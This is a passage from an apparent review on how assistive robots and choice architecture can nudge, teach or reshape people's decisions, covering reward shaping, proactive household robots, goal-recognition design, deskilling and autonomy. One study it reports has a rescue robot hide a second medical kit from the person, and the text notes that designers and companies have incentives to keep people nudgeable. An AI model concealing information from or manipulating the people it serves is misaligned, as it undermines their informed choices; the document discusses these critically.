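| Moves that matched the short-sighted model | 53.8% | 54.2% | 68.7% |
| Moves that matched the standard model | 33.2% | 36.9% | 45.9% |

Both designs gained about 69 points after subtracting the cost, even though the short-sighted model predicted only a little over half of players' moves when they received no offers. A designer can apparently help people a lot with a rough model of how they decide.

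However, the players were short-sighted because the screen hid most of the grid. The experiment therefore shows that the method can compensate for missing information, but not how well it works for people who can see what lies ahead and neglect it. Like Callaway and colleagues, Yu and Ho did not compare their designs with simply telling people what the designer knew, which here would mean showing them the whole grid.

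### Points that reward the right next step

For one kind of change to rewards, the designer can use a formula instead of a search. In *Helping people make better decisions using optimal gamification* (2016), Lieder and Griffiths connected the points and levels that many apps use as motivation with reward shaping, a reinforcement learning technique in which programmers add rewards to guide a program that learns by trial and error. In 2019 they and their colleagues extended the idea to what they called cognitive prostheses, which do some of a person's looking ahead for them.

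Let V(s) be the most reward that anyone could collect from state s onwards. When a person moves from s to a new state s′, the system adds γV(s′) − V(s) points. Together with r, the ordinary reward for the step, the person gets:

r + γV(s′) − V(s)

V is defined so that r + γV(s′) equals V(s) after the best available step, which makes the total zero. After any worse step, r + γV(s′) is less than V(s), so the total is negative. Where chance plays a part, this holds on average. Someone who chooses each step only by its immediate total will therefore do what is best in the long run.

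Ana can make soup for supper or eat crackers. Chopping the vegetables takes 4 points of effort and simmering them takes 2. The finished soup is worth 12, so making it has a net value of 6. Crackers are worth 3 and take no effort. With γ = 1, V is 6 at the start, 10 once she has chopped the vegetables, 12 once the soup is ready and 0 after the meal.

| Step | Ordinary reward | Added points | Total |
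|---|---|---|---|
| Chop the vegetables | −4 | +4 | 0 |
| Simmer the soup | −2 | +2 | 0 |
| Eat the soup | +12 | −12 | 0 |
| Eat crackers instead of chopping | +3 | −6 | −3 |

Without the points, a short-sighted Ana compares −4 with 3 and eats the crackers. With them, she compares 0 with −3 and starts chopping. In effect, the system gives her some of the soup's value while she works and takes it back when she eats.

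The added points total −6 whether Ana makes soup or eats crackers, so they cannot change her plan if she adds everything up. They also give her no reason to keep doing and undoing the same step, because undoing it loses exactly the points that doing it earned. But if a careless scheme gives her 5 points for every carrot she chops, she gains most by chopping carrots all evening. In Lieder and Griffiths's experiments, less principled schemes could push people to rush towards a goal in ways that did more harm than good. Points from the formula made people's decisions less short-sighted, especially when the best course was unpleasant at first.

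The 2019 work included four increasingly realistic experiments and an app that awarded points for items on a to-do list. The results suggest that the points helped people make better decisions faster, procrastinate less, finish work on time and waste less time on unimportant tasks. Working through a to-do list is closer to everyday life than moving around a grid, but the app is still software.

The formula works only if V is correct. Suppose the soup is worth only 8 to Ana, so that making it brings her 2 points and crackers are the better choice. If the system still uses a value of 12, the added points are the same as before, and a short-sighted Ana again compares 0 with −3 and starts chopping. A far-sighted Ana still chooses the crackers, since the added points are equal on both paths. A wrong estimate therefore misleads short-sighted people, whom the system was built to help. Unlike a clear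 label, the points depend on somebody's estimate of what Ana wants.

### A robot arm that moves first

A robot changes a person's surroundings by moving. Robots often start a task before anyone asks, to save time, and this early movement may influence the choice it was meant to support. Newman, Biswas and colleagues (2020) tested this in *Examining the Effects of Anticipatory Robot Assistance on Human Decision Making*, using a robot arm and three bins of unfamiliar candy. Each participant looked at the bins for five seconds while an eye tracker recorded their gaze, then pressed a button, and the arm fetched the bin they had chosen. Participants could keep the candy, which gave them a reason to choose what they wanted.

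In the first two rounds, the arm waited for the button. In the third, it moved early for two-thirds of the participants, towards either the bin their gaze suggested they liked most or the one they seemed to like least. It stayed still for the rest. The analysis covered 99 people, 33 in each group.

When the arm approached the bin predicted to be their favourite, 42% of participants chose that bin, compared with 33% when the arm stayed still. This difference was not statistically significant. The arm also did not significantly increase how often participants chose their predicted least favourite. Participants were significantly more likely to choose the bin the arm approached when it was their predicted favourite than when it was their predicted least favourite, but predictions that were better than chance could produce this result even if the arm had no influence.

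The experiment was too small to be conclusive. If the true figures were 42% and 33%, researchers would need over 400 people in each group for a good chance of detecting the difference. The program also guessed poorly, naming the right bin 44% of the time in earlier rounds, compared with 33% expected by chance.

Participants' comments suggest that a robot can steer people either toward an option or away from it. One felt that the robot "wanted" them to take the middle bin, so they switched to a different one. Another briefly considered changing their mind but took the bin the arm was waiting beside, to make its job easier. Others picked bins to find out whether the arm could reach them. If some people follow a robot and others defy it, the average may hardly change even though many individual choices do. Newman and colleagues also describe an earlier study in which a robot's movements redirected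 about two-thirds of 15 participants, though the effect weakened as people got used to it.

A robot that learns from people's choices may also influence those choices. If it moves towards the crackers and Ana takes them out of politeness, it will record that she likes crackers and move towards them again the next day.

### Help that the person can see

Moving Ana's soup out of the pantry, as in the earlier example, helps only if she knows the robot has moved it. Otherwise, she walks to the pantry, finds no soup and returns to her crackers, scoring 4 − 3 = 1 point instead of the 4.2 she would have averaged without help.

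In *Planning for Proactive Assistance in Environments with Partial Observability*, Kulkarni, Srivastava and Kambhampati (2021) require a robot's plan to reduce the person's effort and to let the person recognize that it has. Among plans that meet both conditions, the program looks for the one that best balances the effort saved against the time the person spends following what the robot does. In six simulated problems, the plans reduced the person's effort by 38% to 80%.

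The researchers then showed online participants illustrated stories about a search-and-rescue robot. In the first study, the participant had to search a floor with several rooms for a medical kit. The robot came out of one room with a wagon, left it in another room and went away. In one version, it also stopped to show what was in the wagon. With this extra action, 25 of 31 participants said the robot was helping them, compared with 6 of 31 without it. In the second study, the extra action was an announcement that four rooms were empty, and the figures were 24 of 27 with it and 6 of 27 without it.

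Participants also thought the task would be easier with the extra action. On a scale from 1 (very hard) to 7 (very easy), they rated the workload at 5.96 with the action and 3.22 without it in the first study, and at 5.55 and 2.74 in the second. Each participant saw both versions, which differed in only one action, so the difference was hard to miss. A busy person in a real building might overlook the same signal, and Kulkarni and colleagues do not model attention. Still, the effects are large, and showing someone what is in a wagon takes a few seconds.

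Their robot may also hide things. In the second study, the participant had to find all the medical kits on the floor. The robot found two, left one in the last room and took the other away, so the person never had to know there were two. The researchers count this as sparing the person unnecessary detail, though a commander who needed both kits might disagree.

### Household robots that act unasked

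At home, a robot often has to work out what needs doing as well as how to do it. *Robots That Take Initiative* (Patel and Chernova, September 2026) studies robots that put objects where they predict a person will need them, without being told to. Patel and Chernova judge such a robot by comparing the person's day with the day the person would have had without it. The robot can help by saving effort or by making more goals achievable, and it does harm when the person has to undo its work.

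Researchers had usually tested robots that rearrange household objects against recordings of what people did without a robot. Those recordings can't show how a robot's mistake affects what happens next. If the robot puts a cereal bowl in the wrong place, the person has to move it, and the robot may then learn from a routine that its own error has disrupted. Patel and Chernova instead tested in three simulated households, where a language model played the user and could accept each change, undo it or move the object elsewhere.

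Earlier methods did badly in this test. One of them, STREAK, had scored 0.677 out of 1 for accuracy on recordings but scored only 0.002 with the simulated user. It created about sixteen extra moves for every ten the user would have made alone. The researchers' own method, GAP, groups a person's past actions into goals such as making breakfast, infers the current goal, predicts the next ones and moves objects accordingly. It also learns which changes the user tends to undo. GAP saved a net 17.7% of the user's moves, while a robot with perfect knowledge of the next moves would have saved 44.4%.

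GAP also disrupted 11.7% of moves by leaving objects where the user did not expect them. If each disruption adds as much effort as about 1.5 ordinary moves, the entire saving disappears (17.7 / 11.7 ≈ 1.5). Searching three cupboards for a bowl could easily take more effort than that.

These figures count physical moves, so they provide little evidence about whether anyone decides better. The simulated users' goals also stay almost fixed, and a robot that learns from routine will tend to support the routine. If Ana eats salty crackers every evening, the robot will set out crackers every evening, which saves her a walk and makes it slightly harder for her to eat less salt. To help her change, the robot would need information showing that she wants to.

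A robot may help people more by not doing everything for them. In *Smart Help*, Cao, Wang and colleagues (2024) trained a simulated household robot to estimate what a person is trying to do and which steps they cannot manage, and to help only with those steps. If Ana can make coffee but cannot reach the cup, the robot gets the cup down and leaves the rest to her. The researchers want to give people room to practise and to protect their self-esteem, and they include the person's emotional reaction in the robot's objective. But the person in their tests was also simulated, so the tests do not show whether real people feel better about this kind of help.

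### Making people easier to predict

Some designers rearrange a room so that a robot can tell sooner what a person wants. If Ana's soup and crackers are both at the far end of the kitchen, the robot cannot tell which she wants until she gets there. If the designers move the crackers to the opposite side, her first step shows which she wants. The robot can then start warming the soup a little earlier, but Ana still has just as much to think about and may have to walk further.

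Goal recognition design means arranging an environment so that people's actions reveal their goals sooner. Researchers often measure a layout by the largest number of steps a person can take before revealing their goal. Kasumba, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Data-Driven Goal Recognition Design for General Behavioral Agents*, reduced this number by blocking and unblocking squares on a grid. They first recorded 200 online workers navigating such grids and trained a model on the recordings. The model correctly predicted 84% of moves by people it had not been trained on, compared with 71% when assuming that people always take a shortest path. They then redesigned 30 grids and tested them with another 200 workers. In the new layouts, people heading for different goals shared fewer moves, and an algorithm could identify their goals more accurately from the start of their routes.

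Both measures describe how well the observer performs. Kasumba and colleagues acknowledge that better models of human behaviour raise privacy concerns and could be misused for surveillance. A shop could use the same method to learn what customers are looking for before they reach the shelf.

Tung, in *Proactive Environment Design to Enhance Reward Alignment and Human Intent Prediction* (2026), applies the idea to people and robots that share a workspace. The robot can change where objects lie, or show the person virtual obstacles through augmented reality, so that the person's movements reveal their goal more clearly. Tung also generates scenarios in which a person's choice between two courses of action will tell the robot as much as possible about their preferences. Formally, Tung defines environment design as a change to an MDP's transitions:

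max over T of [ max over π of E(Σ γᵗ R(sₜ, aₜ)) ]

T stands for the transitions. The inner maximum assumes the best possible behaviour in every layout, the assumption Yu and Ho found risky when people are short-sighted.

Better prediction can still benefit the person, for instance by helping a robot stay out of their way or hand over the right tool. But a designer has to check this separately, since a layout can allow perfect prediction and still make the person's tasks take longer. An assistant could include both in its objective by counting what it learns only when this leads to better help.

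### How close anyone has come to the full proposal

None of these researchers has fully tested Ho and Griffiths' suggestion. A full test would need a robot that predicts how a person with limited attention will decide, changes their physical surroundings accordingly, and leaves them with better decisions or less effort. Yu and Ho's experiment and the work on points included both the prediction and the improved decisions, but took place on screens. Patel and Chernova's robot rearranges objects in simulated homes to save physical effort. Newman and colleagues studied real choices with a real robot arm, but they were looking for unintended influence, and the arm had no model of how much effort a decision takes.

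Their set-up could be adapted fairly easily. The arm could turn three packets of food so that the salt content faces the participant, and researchers could compare these participants' choices with those of people who have to pick up each packet to read it. They would first ask how much each person cares about salt, taste and price, so that they could judge the choices by that person's own standards. They would also time the decisions. Another group should hear a plain recommendation from the robot, since that is the simplest alternative.

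## Teaching people to decide, or letting them arrange their own choices

A boost improves a person's skill at deciding, so Ana could also use that skill in a supermarket, where someone else has arranged the shelves to sell things. Hertwig and Grüne-Yanoff (2017), in *Nudging and Boosting*, contrast boosts with nudges, which change people's behaviour directly without improving their abilities.

They suggest telling a nudge from a boost by taking the intervention away. If people go back to what they did before, it was probably a nudge, and if the change lasts, it was more likely a boost. The distinction isn't always clear, since a cafeteria that nudges the same customers for years may give them habits that outlast the nudge.

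### Improving a skill

Hertwig and Ryall (2019), in *Nudge Versus Boost*, describe a medical decision that many people get wrong. Among patients with certain bowel symptoms, 5% have cancer. A test detects 90% of the cancers but also gives a false alarm for 10% of the other patients. A patient who tests positive has a 32% chance of having cancer, but it is easy to mistake the 90% detection rate for that chance. Counting patients makes the mistake easier to avoid. Of 1,000 such patients, 50 have cancer and 45 of them test positive, while 95 of the 950 without cancer also test positive. So 45 of the 140 positive results, or 32%, come from patients with cancer.

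A doctor who presents the figures this way helps the patient with one decision. Hertwig and Grüne-Yanoff call this a short-term boost, and accept that it largely overlaps with informative nudges such as nutrition labels. The large type on Ana's screen is also on the border between a boost and a nudge. A long-term boost would teach patients to turn percentages into counts themselves. In one study Hertwig and Grüne-Yanoff cite, people learned to do this from a computer tutorial and could still do it just as well 15 weeks later.

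The lessons can be very simple. Hertwig and Grüne-Yanoff also describe a course that taught owners of tiny businesses to keep business and household money in separate drawers, and to write an IOU whenever they moved cash from one to the other. The course improved their financial practices more than a standard accounting course did.

One argument for boosts is that they work only if the person cooperates, whereas a default can work on people who never notice it. The teacher therefore has to say what a boost is for, and anyone who dislikes the aim can decline.

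A boost can also last after the helper has gone and work in places the helper never controlled. Kozyreva, Lewandowsky and Hertwig (2020), in *Citizens Versus the Internet*, think this matters most online, where companies have far more data and power over the choice environment than any public-spirited designer.

Finally, a helper that teaches people needs to know less about their goals than one that arranges their choices for them. In *Self-Nudging and the Citizen Choice Architect*, Reijula and Hertwig (2020) imagine a man who craves sweets, knows that they make him gain weight and thinks they are worth it. A robot that moved his sweets out of reach would be treating a deliberate choice as a mistake. If it taught him to read labels instead, he could use the skill or ignore it. The robot would still have to guess which skill was worth his time, but a wrong guess would waste an hour, whereas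 a badly chosen default could make every supper worse.

### Computing a strategy worth teaching

Teaching people a good rule requires finding one first. Callaway, Jain and colleagues (2022), in *Leveraging artificial intelligence to improve people's planning strategies*, did so with the same theory that produces calculated nudges. Their program also uses a metalevel MDP, but it searches for a better way of thinking in a given environment rather than for a better environment.

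In the main task, a player moves a spider from the centre of a web to its edge in three steps. The player gains or loses 2 or 4 points on the first step, 4 or 8 on the second, and 24 or 48 on the third, with every value equally likely. Before moving, the player can uncover the value of any location, losing 1 point for each one uncovered.

If the player may uncover only one location, she goes there if its value is positive and otherwise takes another route, which is worth 0 on average. Uncovering a first step gains her (2 + 4) / 4 − 1 = 0.5 points, a second step (4 + 8) / 4 − 1 = 2, and a final step (24 + 48) / 4 − 1 = 17. So she should look at the end of the route first, although many people start with the nearest step.

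Players can uncover as many locations as they like, so the full calculation has to include what each click makes possible later:

Q(b, c) = E[r(b, c, b′) + max Q(b′, c′)]

As before, b is a belief, c is a step of thinking (here a click or the decision to stop), r is its immediate reward, and b′ is the belief that follows. Q is the long-run value of a step of thinking. The program computes Q backwards, starting from situations where nothing remains to uncover. The best strategy is short enough to explain in a sentence or two. A person following it looks at the possible final locations and, as soon as a 48 appears, goes there without checking anything on the way. If no 48 appears, the person goes to the best ending, looking at earlier steps only to break a tie.

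The tutor then watches people practise and scores each click by how much worse it was than the best one available:

loss = max Q(b, c′) − Q(b, c)

A player who makes a poor click has to wait, and the screen highlights what she should have uncovered. The tutor resembles the cognitive prostheses described earlier, but it rewards good thinking instead of good actions, and people then have to decide without its help.

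Callaway and colleagues compared the tutor with ordinary practice and with feedback on the spider's moves, such as "You should have gone left". They then tested everyone without feedback. A score of 0 means doing no better than a random route, and 100 means matching the best strategy or a close approximation to it.

| Test | Tutor | Feedback on moves | Practice only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same task | 94.4 | 73.5 | 77.0 |
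| Five-step flight planning, straight away | 74.6 | 57.0 | 57.5 |
| Five-step flight planning, a day later | 81.2 | 49.0 | 57.6 |
| A web where all steps matter equally (separate tutor) | 77.2 | 63.0 | 59.0 |
| Planning a cheap road trip | 52.2 | 48.8 | 43.9 |

In the first four tests, the tutor clearly beat both alternatives. It worked by changing where people looked. The people it taught started from a final location in 98% of test rounds, compared with 66% for people who had only practised. This is good evidence that people can learn a computed strategy and remember it for at least a day.

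The road-trip results in the last row are less encouraging. People looked up hotel prices for a trip that had to end in a city with an airport, where prices varied most. Planning backwards, as they had learned to do, was therefore still a good strategy, but the tutor's advantage over practice shrank to about 8 points, and its advantage over feedback on moves was not statistically significant. People who had planned backwards almost every time in training checked an airport hotel first on only 46% of their trips. Callaway and colleagues expect even less transfer in everyday life, because both tasks were part of one online session and participants could easily guess that the tasks were related.

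In a further experiment, people kept using the strategy in an environment where it had no particular advantage. They had learned the strategy but not when to use it, and the researchers think this problem should be solved before anyone deploys such tutors.

A household robot would also have trouble copying the teaching method. It could see which packets Ana picks up and in what order, which is a fair substitute for clicks. But Callaway and colleagues found that the feedback improved scores significantly only when it combined a waiting time with advice; tested separately, neither did. Ana would soon stop using a robot that made her wait ten seconds whenever she read the wrong label.

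### Setting up one's own nudges

Ana could also learn how choice environments work and then arrange her own. Reijula and Hertwig call this self-nudging. Someone who eats too much chocolate spread can keep it in the fridge, so that they have to wait for it to soften before they can spread it. Someone who checks social media too often can make a news site the browser's home page. People already do this when they balance a letter on the door handle so that they cannot leave without it.

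Reijula and Hertwig count self-nudging as a boost, because the person has to understand why the change works. But it needs less persistence than most skills. Ana has to be motivated when she moves the biscuits to the back of the cupboard, but after that the new arrangement works even on evenings when she is tired. She can also be stricter with herself than a nudge allows, for example by not keeping biscuits at all.

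The evidence for self-nudging is still thin. Reijula and Hertwig say their examples are illustrations that nobody has tested as self-nudges. They also concede that self-nudging does not determine what a person really wants. An enthusiast could over-manage their life, although Reijula and Hertwig agree with the economist Thomas Schelling that too little self-control is the more common problem.

A robot that took such instructions would do the work of carrying them out. On Sunday afternoon, Ana might tell it to keep the crisps on the high shelf and put cut vegetables on the counter at six. It could explain other options, such as a default, a reminder or a delay, and roughly how well each tends to work. It would keep a list of her arrangements, undo any of them on request, and check after a month whether she still wanted them. People tend to let their own arrangements lapse, but a robot can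 put the crisps back on the high shelf every day.

The hard case is when Ana asks for the crisps at ten in the evening. Reijula and Hertwig open their paper with Odysseus, who told his crew to tie him to the mast and ignore whatever he said while the Sirens were singing. A robot could apply the same principle only if Ana had told it to, so it should ask her on Sunday how hard the rule should be to break. She might choose a five-minute wait. The robot then doesn't have to decide which of her requests reflects what she really wants, although it must still recognize exceptions, such as when she has guests.

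### Nudging people who think

Both boosts and self-nudges assume that people can understand what is influencing them. In *Nudges for people who think*, Szollosi, Wang-Ly and Newell (2025) argue that ordinary nudges depend on this understanding too. They reject the common view that people are "cognitive misers" who avoid mental effort and react to their surroundings without noticing. They point out that people do crosswords and play chess for fun, and that many studies that seemed to show unconscious influences on behaviour have failed to replicate.

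On their account, a nudge's effect depends on how far the designer and the person see the decision in the same way. They may differ about the facts, such as which foods are unhealthy, or about how much the choice matters. Szollosi and colleagues then distinguish three ways in which a nudge can work:

- if the two agree on both the facts and their importance, it can remind the person of a goal that had slipped their mind;
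- if they disagree somewhat, it can persuade, for instance when an employee takes a recommended pension fund as advice from someone who knows more;
- if they disagree strongly, it can work only by implying a threat, as a personal letter about unpaid tax does.

Turning the packets round will help Ana if she wants less salt and forgets, but it will make no difference if she doesn't care about salt. Szollosi and colleagues therefore want designers to ask people how they understand a decision before choosing a nudge, and to accept that the designer may be the one who is wrong.

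Their paper offers a theory but no new experiment, and the theory could explain almost any result after the fact, since researchers can always say that a nudge failed because people saw things differently. The theory becomes testable if researchers measure the agreement first and predict who will respond. It is also more compatible with resource rationality than the paper's criticism of the "cognitive miser" view suggests, since neither theory treats saving effort as laziness.

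The theory roughly suggests that an assistant may only need to rearrange the counter for someone who knows the facts and cares about them, because she has little to learn. It also suggests that someone who cares but has the facts wrong would gain more from being taught.

### When teaching is a poor use of attention

Learning itself takes time and attention. A lesson is worth it if:

number of later uses × share of them in which the person remembers it × gain per use > effort of learning

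Suppose learning to compare salt levels takes effort worth 30 points to Ana and gains her 2 points each time she uses it. If she remembers to use it on every shopping trip, she breaks even after 15 trips. If she remembers on half of them, she breaks even after 30. A lesson on choosing a washing machine would have to gain her far more per use, because she may buy one only every ten years and will have forgotten the lesson by then. For rare decisions, a good default or plain advice is usually better than teaching. General skills, such as turning percentages into counts, are an exception because they apply to many decisions, even if each one is rare.

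Hertwig, Michie and colleagues (2025), in *Moving from nudging to boosting*, urge policymakers to shift towards boosts. A recent field trial gives only modest support for this shift. Paunov, Grüne-Yanoff and colleagues (2026), in *A randomized field experiment comparing nudges and boosts for household electricity conservation*, followed 140 participants in Stockholm student housing for 24 weeks. One group saw their weekly electricity use next to other participants' averages, with a smiling or frowning face. Another group stuck QR codes beside the stove, sink, fridge and shower, and could scan them for new energy-saving tips every week. A third group received neither.

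Winter raised consumption in the third group by about 5.8 kWh a week. Relative to that increase, the nudge saved 2.0 kWh a week and the boost 1.9. The two groups stayed level throughout, although the researchers had predicted that the boost would save more and that its lead would grow as people learned. Participants scanned fewer tips over time, fewer than one a week by the end, and neither intervention had a statistically significant effect in the last six weeks analysed. The boost group's score on an energy quiz rose only slightly relative to the third group's, and the difference was of borderline statistical significance. Savings appeared only among people who were both fairly knowledgeable and keen to protect the environment at the start.

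So the boost failed mostly at the teaching stage, and improving the course might help. The trial also didn't test the main claim for boosts, that their effects last after the intervention ends, because Paunov and colleagues measured electricity use only while both interventions were running. A boost that only matched a nudge during the trial would still be the better choice if its effect lasted for years afterwards.

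### Why a helper may prefer not to teach

Hertwig and Ryall used an economic model to study when a policymaker would choose to nudge and when to boost. They made boosts as attractive as possible by assuming that a boost is free, immediate and permanent. In the model, a boosted person always makes the best choice the evidence allows, and nudges no longer affect them.

If the policymaker wants what the person wants, a nudge can sometimes work as well as a boost. In one example, a man who gets little exercise needs a light meal on 80% of days, but he misjudges this and chooses correctly only 60% of the time. Nudging him towards a light meal every day raises his accuracy to 80%, and so does a boost. In practice the nudge would be better, because real boosts take effort. Boosts are better when the person's mistake does not depend on anything the policymaker can rearrange. If the man were convinced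 that he was very active, he would order a large meal however the cafeteria was arranged, and only a boost could help him.

The picture changes when the two sometimes disagree and the decisions keep coming. Let q be the share of decisions on which they agree, a what the policymaker gains by getting their way in those, and b what they gain in the rest. In simplified form, the policymaker's average result per decision is:

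always nudging: q × a + (1 − q) × b

after a boost: q × a − (1 − q) × b

The first line is larger whenever the policymaker and the person disagree at all. A policymaker who agrees with the person 99 times out of 100 still never boosts, even though boosting would require no resources, because it would remove the policymaker's power to nudge the person on the hundredth occasion.

A boost becomes possible if nudges do not work on the decisions where the two agree. The policymaker then boosts only if:

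δ ≤ (q × a) / ((1 − q) × b)

Here δ is how much the next decision counts relative to this one. If a and b are equal and q is 0.45, the limit is about 0.82, so a patient policymaker with δ = 0.95 keeps the person nudgeable, while an impatient one with δ = 0.7 teaches them. Politicians who think only of the next election may therefore be more willing to educate voters than those who expect to stay in office.

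Hertwig and Ryall also gave the policymaker a three-period term and a bonus if the person is satisfied at the end. This encourages a little boosting, but never in the first period. The policymaker boosts later only if the bonus is large enough and poor results have put it at risk without ruling it out. As long as the person happens to do well, the policymaker keeps nudging.

This can happen even when the policymaker means well. In another example, an elderly patient with bowel symptoms prefers natural remedies unless he has cancer, but the policymaker sincerely believes conventional drugs would be better for him if he has the milder disease. By his own standards, the patient decides correctly 90% of the time when left alone, 95% after a boost and 10% when nudged.

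The model assumes that people never see through a nudge, however often it works against them. If Szollosi and colleagues are right, people often do see through nudges, and a policymaker who abuses them will gradually lose the power to use them. But the basic incentive also applies to household robots. A company that sells both the robot and the groceries has a b above zero, and a customer who has learned to choose well may also stop paying for the robot.

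### Losing a skill by relying on help

An assistant can also leave people less skilled than they would have been without it. Hamsa Bastani and colleagues (2025), in *Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning*, gave high-school students in Turkey a chatbot for practising mathematics. Their practice grades rose by 48%, but in an exam without the chatbot they scored 17% lower than students who had never had it. Another version, which gave hints that teachers had helped to design, largely avoided this harm.

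Adults can be affected too. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026), 52 software developers worked with an unfamiliar programming library. Those with an AI assistant did not finish significantly faster, and they scored 50% on a quiz afterwards, compared with 67% for those without. Experienced doctors may also lose skill. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) covers four Polish clinics that had introduced AI to spot growths in the bowel. When doctors worked without the AI, they found growths in 22.4% of examinations, down from 28.4% before it was introduced. This was not a randomized trial, so something else that changed at the same time may explain the drop.

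In all three studies the AI did part of the task itself. A robot that turns packets so that Ana can see the labels still leaves her to compare them, so she keeps practising, whereas one that serves a default soup every day decides for her. We might therefore expect defaults to weaken her skill more than clear labels do, but these studies did not test that. The loss would matter most when she has to choose without the robot, as she does every time she goes shopping.

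### A trial of teaching against rearranging

Researchers could compare the two approaches by giving similar robots to several hundred households and randomly assigning each household to one of five groups. The robot would rearrange the kitchen in the first group, teach in the second, do both in the third, and only fetch and carry in the fourth. People in the fifth group would instruct the robot themselves. Before the study began, everyone would say what they wanted from their food and answer questions about what is in it. Researchers could then judge choices by each person's own goals and check whether shared understanding predicts who responds.

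After three months the robots would stop helping with food choices, and the researchers would keep measuring those choices for three more, both at home and in a shop. They would include an everyday decision, such as choosing snacks, and a rare one, such as choosing a phone contract, and count the hours people spent learning as a drawback of teaching. If boosts work as their supporters expect, the taught households should keep most of their gains and show some of them in the shop, while the households that relied on rearrangement go back to choosing as they did before. If the latter end up choosing worse than households whose robots only fetched and carried, the help has weakened a skill, and a robot should then teach people to make at least the decisions they will also face without it.

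## Whether reshaping someone's choices respects their autonomy

A trial like this could show which kind of help leaves people eating better, but not whether it is acceptable for a robot to rearrange someone's kitchen to change what they eat. Critics who object to nudging on grounds of autonomy would object even if the results were good, because they care about how a person makes a choice as well as how it turns out.

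### Three accounts of autonomy

Philosophers disagree about what people need in order to govern their own choices. Wachner, Adriaanse and De Ridder (2020), in *And How Would That Make You Feel?*, list three ideas from the debate on nudging: freedom of choice, agency, and self-constitution, which means being able to realize one's own goals and aspirations. Schubert (2015) describes becoming an agent in this last sense as a task that takes a lifetime. For an assistant that rearranges things from day to day, three narrower accounts are more useful:

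- options: a person is autonomous if she has enough alternatives and can take any of them without much trouble;
- own reasons: she is autonomous if what moves her is something she would accept as a reason;
- independence: she is autonomous if nobody else can direct her choices at will, whether or not they currently do.

Suppose Ana's robot puts fruit at the front of the counter and biscuits on a high shelf that she can reach with a stool. Small changes to this example produce different verdicts under the three accounts.

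| What happens | Options | Own reasons | Independence |
|---|---|---|---|
| The robot moves the food unasked, and Ana takes fruit because she sees it first | Respected | Not respected | Not respected |
| Ana orders the change, and later takes fruit because she sees it first | Respected | Not respected when she takes it | Respected |
| The robot only tells her how much sugar is in each food, but its maker can change what it tells her at any time | Respected | Respected | Not respected |
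| Ana tells the robot to lock the biscuits away until Sunday | Not respected | Respected | Respected |

The verdict in the second row comes from *The Ethics of Nudge* (Bovens, 2008). Bovens argues that a dieter acts autonomously when she rearranges her own fridge, but not when she then picks the carrots because they are in front, since their position is no reason to eat them. He still sees little to object to, because she set up the influence herself. The third row reflects what political philosophers call the republican view of freedom, on which a person who has a master is unfree even if the master is kind.

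### Influence that bypasses deliberation

The philosophers Daniel Hausman and Brynn Welch gave the best-known objection in 2010. Gingerich (2015) quotes their claim that attempts to undermine people's control over their own deliberation are "prima facie as threatening to liberty, broadly understood, as is overt coercion". Collins's *Do nudges diminish autonomy?* reproduces a passage in which they compare a driver who wears a seat belt only because she has to with a man who brushes his teeth because of a subliminal message. The driver has fewer options but has still made a choice, while the man has lost some control over his own thinking. A nudge can therefore be worse than a law in this respect, even though it forbids nothing.

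Bovens uses car radios to explain what goes wrong in such cases. People often add an expensive radio when they buy a new car, though they would never pay that much for the same radio a day later. Once someone points this out, they typically try to be more consistent, either by skipping the radio or by deciding it is worth the money on either day. Their correction suggests they had been acting on a rule they could not identify with. Bovens thinks the same is true of customers who take a dish because it comes early in the line, and he adds that such techniques work best when people do not notice them.

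He also worries that, in the long run, people whose surroundings always steer them well may take less responsibility for their own welfare, which he calls infantilisation. He doesn't claim to have evidence for this effect and notes that it would be hard to measure. Nudges could also have the opposite effect if people acquire a taste for what they were nudged towards.

Neil Levy (2019) argues in *Nudge, nudge, wink, wink* that well-designed nudges give people reasons rather than bypass their reasoning, and that the mental processes they engage exist to respond to such reasons. He treats a default or a prominent position as an implicit recommendation, which is usually sensible to follow. In one study he discusses, 54% of lung specialists said they would order a scan for a patient described to them. When other specialists read that a colleague had already ordered the scan but it had not yet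 taken place, only 29% cancelled it. The researchers saw this as an irrational bias because the symptoms were the same, but Levy replies that a qualified colleague's decision is also evidence.

People also rely more on defaults when they are tired or busy. Levy thinks this is reasonable, even if it looks lazy, because it makes sense to give more weight to other people's judgement when one's own is temporarily worse.

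This reply applies to an assistive robot only if its arrangement conveys a judgement about the options. If Ana's robot puts fruit in front because fruit suits her goals, she can reasonably treat the position as advice. But a robot that calculates the effect of many arrangements will also find some that influence her without conveying a judgement. Ana may take fruit more often from a blue bowl than from a white one, for example, although the colour gives her no information about the fruit. Levy allows that some nudges may work without giving reasons, and that others give bad reasons and undermine autonomy much as lies do. A company exploits Ana's trust in this way if it puts its most profitable biscuits where she expects to find the robot's advice.

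Levy's case is strongest for what he calls nudges to reason, which change behaviour by making people more responsive to genuine evidence (*Nudges in a post-truth world*, Levy, 2017). One example is arranging for people to hear a fact from a source they will not dismiss. The philosopher Geoff Keeling objected that Levy had not shown that even these nudges respect autonomy. Levy replied in *Nudges to reason* (2017) that Keeling had shown at most that they may threaten autonomy when used in certain ways. Enlarging the sugar figures on Ana's screen seems to be a nudge to reason, as long as the robot enlarges all of them.

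### What resource rationality changes

Bovens asks why a person should favour the first item over later ones. According to resource rationality, the reason is that taking the first item saves further searching. Someone who takes it can explain why, and may well continue to do so after learning that people tend to favour first items.

Parmer (2023), in *Nudges, Nudging, and Self-Guidance Under the Influence*, develops this answer. He complains that many definitions describe nudges as exploiting people's biases or deficiencies, which makes nudging sound wrong before anyone has argued that it is. He proposes a neutral definition in three parts:

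- a nudge is a feature of a situation that enables someone to use a rule of thumb they are already disposed to use;
- the person is nudged when something triggers that disposition;
- they perform a nudged action if they then act on the rule.

In one of his examples, an office cafeteria has bowls of fruit at the entrance and trays of cookies at the far end, below waist height. An employee in a hurry reasons well if she takes the first thing that is good enough, which will probably be fruit. She has judged it by her own standards, and she can walk on if she thinks something much better lies ahead.

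Parmer derives three requirements for responsible nudging. The rule of thumb that a nudge relies on should suit the situation, it should draw on the person's own view of what matters, and the person's reasons for doing otherwise should be able to override it. A bowl that influences a choice only through its colour fails the second requirement. He knows of no direct test of the third, so it is still unclear how reliably people's reasons for doing otherwise override a nudge.

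On this view, an assistant can influence Ana without treating her as irrational. In *On the Supposed Evidence for Libertarian Paternalism*, Gigerenzer (2015) objects to justifying nudging by people's lack of rationality, though not to nudging itself. He thinks this justification blames only individual minds and draws attention away from the institutions that take advantage of people.

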